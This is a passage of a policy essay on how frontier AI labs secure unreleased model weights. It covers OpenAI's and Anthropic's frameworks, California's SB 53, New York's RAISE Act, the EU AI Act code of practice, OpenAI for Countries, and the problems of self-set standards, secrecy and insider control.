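The episode also showed that a lab can get little warning before a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI had days between the first worrying results and its announcement. More secure chips and buildings take years, so a lab has to start on them long before its tests show that a model needs them. OpenAI's framework calls for work to begin when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but that may still be too late for hardware.

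Anthropic began reassigning product engineers to security in April and explained the move in a post on 31 August. This kind of preparation is hard to write into an if-then rule because it has to happen before the rule's condition is met.

### What the law adds

Most of these promises are voluntary, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) makes some of them legal duties. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't set a security level or require any particular technology.

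Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as one if it results in death or injury. A lab that discovers a copy of its weights has left its network may therefore have no duty to report it under this law if there is no sign that anyone has been hurt. This gap is significant because the authorities would be most useful before the thief used the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

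The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter has to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's measures include encrypting stored weights, with the keys held in a trusted platform module (TPM), and using attested trusted execution environments (TEEs) where appropriate. A company may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

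The code doesn't require this security for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since stealing the inferior model would add little danger. A lab's duties can therefore shrink when another company publishes the weights of a better model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. The company encrypts unreleased weights at rest and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and logs and monitors that access. It limits how quickly authorised staff can send requests to interfaces that reach the weights, screens employees and contractors, and blocks most outgoing connections by default. Outside auditors check some of the controls. OpenAI doesn't claim to encrypt weights in use, although it says its list of controls isn't exhaustive.

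This document applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework applies to risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its top tier for cyber capabilities has almost the same definition as the framework's Critical tier, but it doesn't repeat the framework's rule to halt development. OpenAI promises only that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough safeguards.

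OpenAI (2026) presents the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document. Keeping the voluntary framework separate from the compliance document lets a lab make ambitious promises without automatically turning them into legal obligations, and weaken them later without changing the compliance document. The compliance document, rather than the better-known framework, therefore shows what a regulator could enforce.

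### Data centres in other countries

Through OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI partners with governments that want AI infrastructure. In its security terms for the programme, OpenAI promises hardware-backed security, strong cryptography, and a "zero-trust" design, in which systems check every request, including those from inside the network. It also says its defences will cover physical attacks, insiders and suppliers, and will get stronger as its models become more capable.

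Under the terms, nobody may access OpenAI's models, intellectual property or information systems without its direct approval, and the company will continue to oversee everyone with access. OpenAI will also assess the risks before each deployment of a new model, because some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain locations. A country could therefore pay for a data centre and still be unable to run OpenAI's best model there.

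The right to withhold a model is probably the strongest protection, since weights that never reach a building can't leak from it. Approving staff helps guard against ordinary insiders but can't stop the host country's police or intelligence services from entering the building or pressuring a local technician. Hardware-backed security may not stop them either, since they could get physical access to the machines.

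OpenAI doesn't specify a RAND security level or explain what it would do if a partner government demanded access. It says it is working with the US agencies that oversee export controls, which could impose stricter conditions than OpenAI's. The document is a statement of principles for a political audience, and the contracts may contain much more detail.

### Self-set standards and secrecy

A company has an obvious conflict of interest when it writes its own security standard, judges whether it has met that standard and can change it at any time. The revisions described above give some support to critics of this arrangement. Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers shortly before adopting it, and later dropped its commitment not to train dangerous models without adequate protection. OpenAI had not defined a standard for its strictest rule when it needed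 one.

The labs' best reply is that nobody yet knows what adequate security for these models is, so a fixed standard would soon be wrong. The labs also sometimes report their own failures. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques out of others. It has since expanded the ways employees can report violations of its policy. Such disclosures are a good sign, but outsiders learn only about the failures a company notices and chooses to publish.

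Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers have to make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. It worries that labs will have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. To judge security, these third parties would need a detailed standard, and several are in preparation. The NIST (2026) agenda for a July 2026 workshop included talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 Task Force's draft, a framework for AI data centres from the US government's AI standards centre, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's work on attestation involving several parties. Standards discussed at a workshop are still far from being requirements, but an auditor with a finished SL3 standard could test a lab against criteria the lab didn't write.

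Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge a lab's security. A lab has good reason not to publish its weak points, but it may also have commercial reasons to withhold the same facts, and readers can't tell whether a redacted passage would have helped a spy, a competitor or a critic. OpenAI reserves the right to redact its safety disclosures to protect either intellectual property or safety, and Anthropic removes details about its training methods and partners from its Risk Reports.

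Confidential review can solve much of this problem. An outside expert could read the full report, inspect the systems and state publicly whether the redactions hide anything that changes the conclusion. This works only if the lab can't choose a friendly reviewer or suppress the verdict. Anthropic's trust has some power over the choice of reviewers, whereas OpenAI asks third parties to evaluate models or test safeguards only when it decides a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

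Stronger security can also unintentionally reduce scrutiny. Independent researchers learn a great deal from studying a model's weights, and a lab that keeps the weights in one guarded building will let fewer people study them. Outside testers may also have to meet new requirements. In August, OpenAI said it would give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work. A government institute can probably afford to follow them, but a small university group may not be able to. Labs could instead let testers work inside the secure environment, but the testers would then depend on the company for access, tools and permission to publish.

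The most difficult objection to weight security is that if a lab keeps its best model for internal use and guards it well, a few people control abilities that no one else has. Theft would be a poor remedy, because it would give the model to whoever was best at stealing, most likely a state or a criminal group. But keeping outsiders away from the weights does not restrain the people who run the company.

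The three labs treat this danger differently. Google DeepMind thinks background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with insider misuse at its current thresholds. OpenAI gives its chief executive the final decision on safeguards, subject to the board. Anthropic wants controls that would bind even its chief executive once models can automate research, but only as a recommendation for the whole industry. The technology for such controls partly exists, since a lab can split a key into shares so that no one person can use it. This would restrain a company's leaders only if people they couldn't dismiss held some of the shares.
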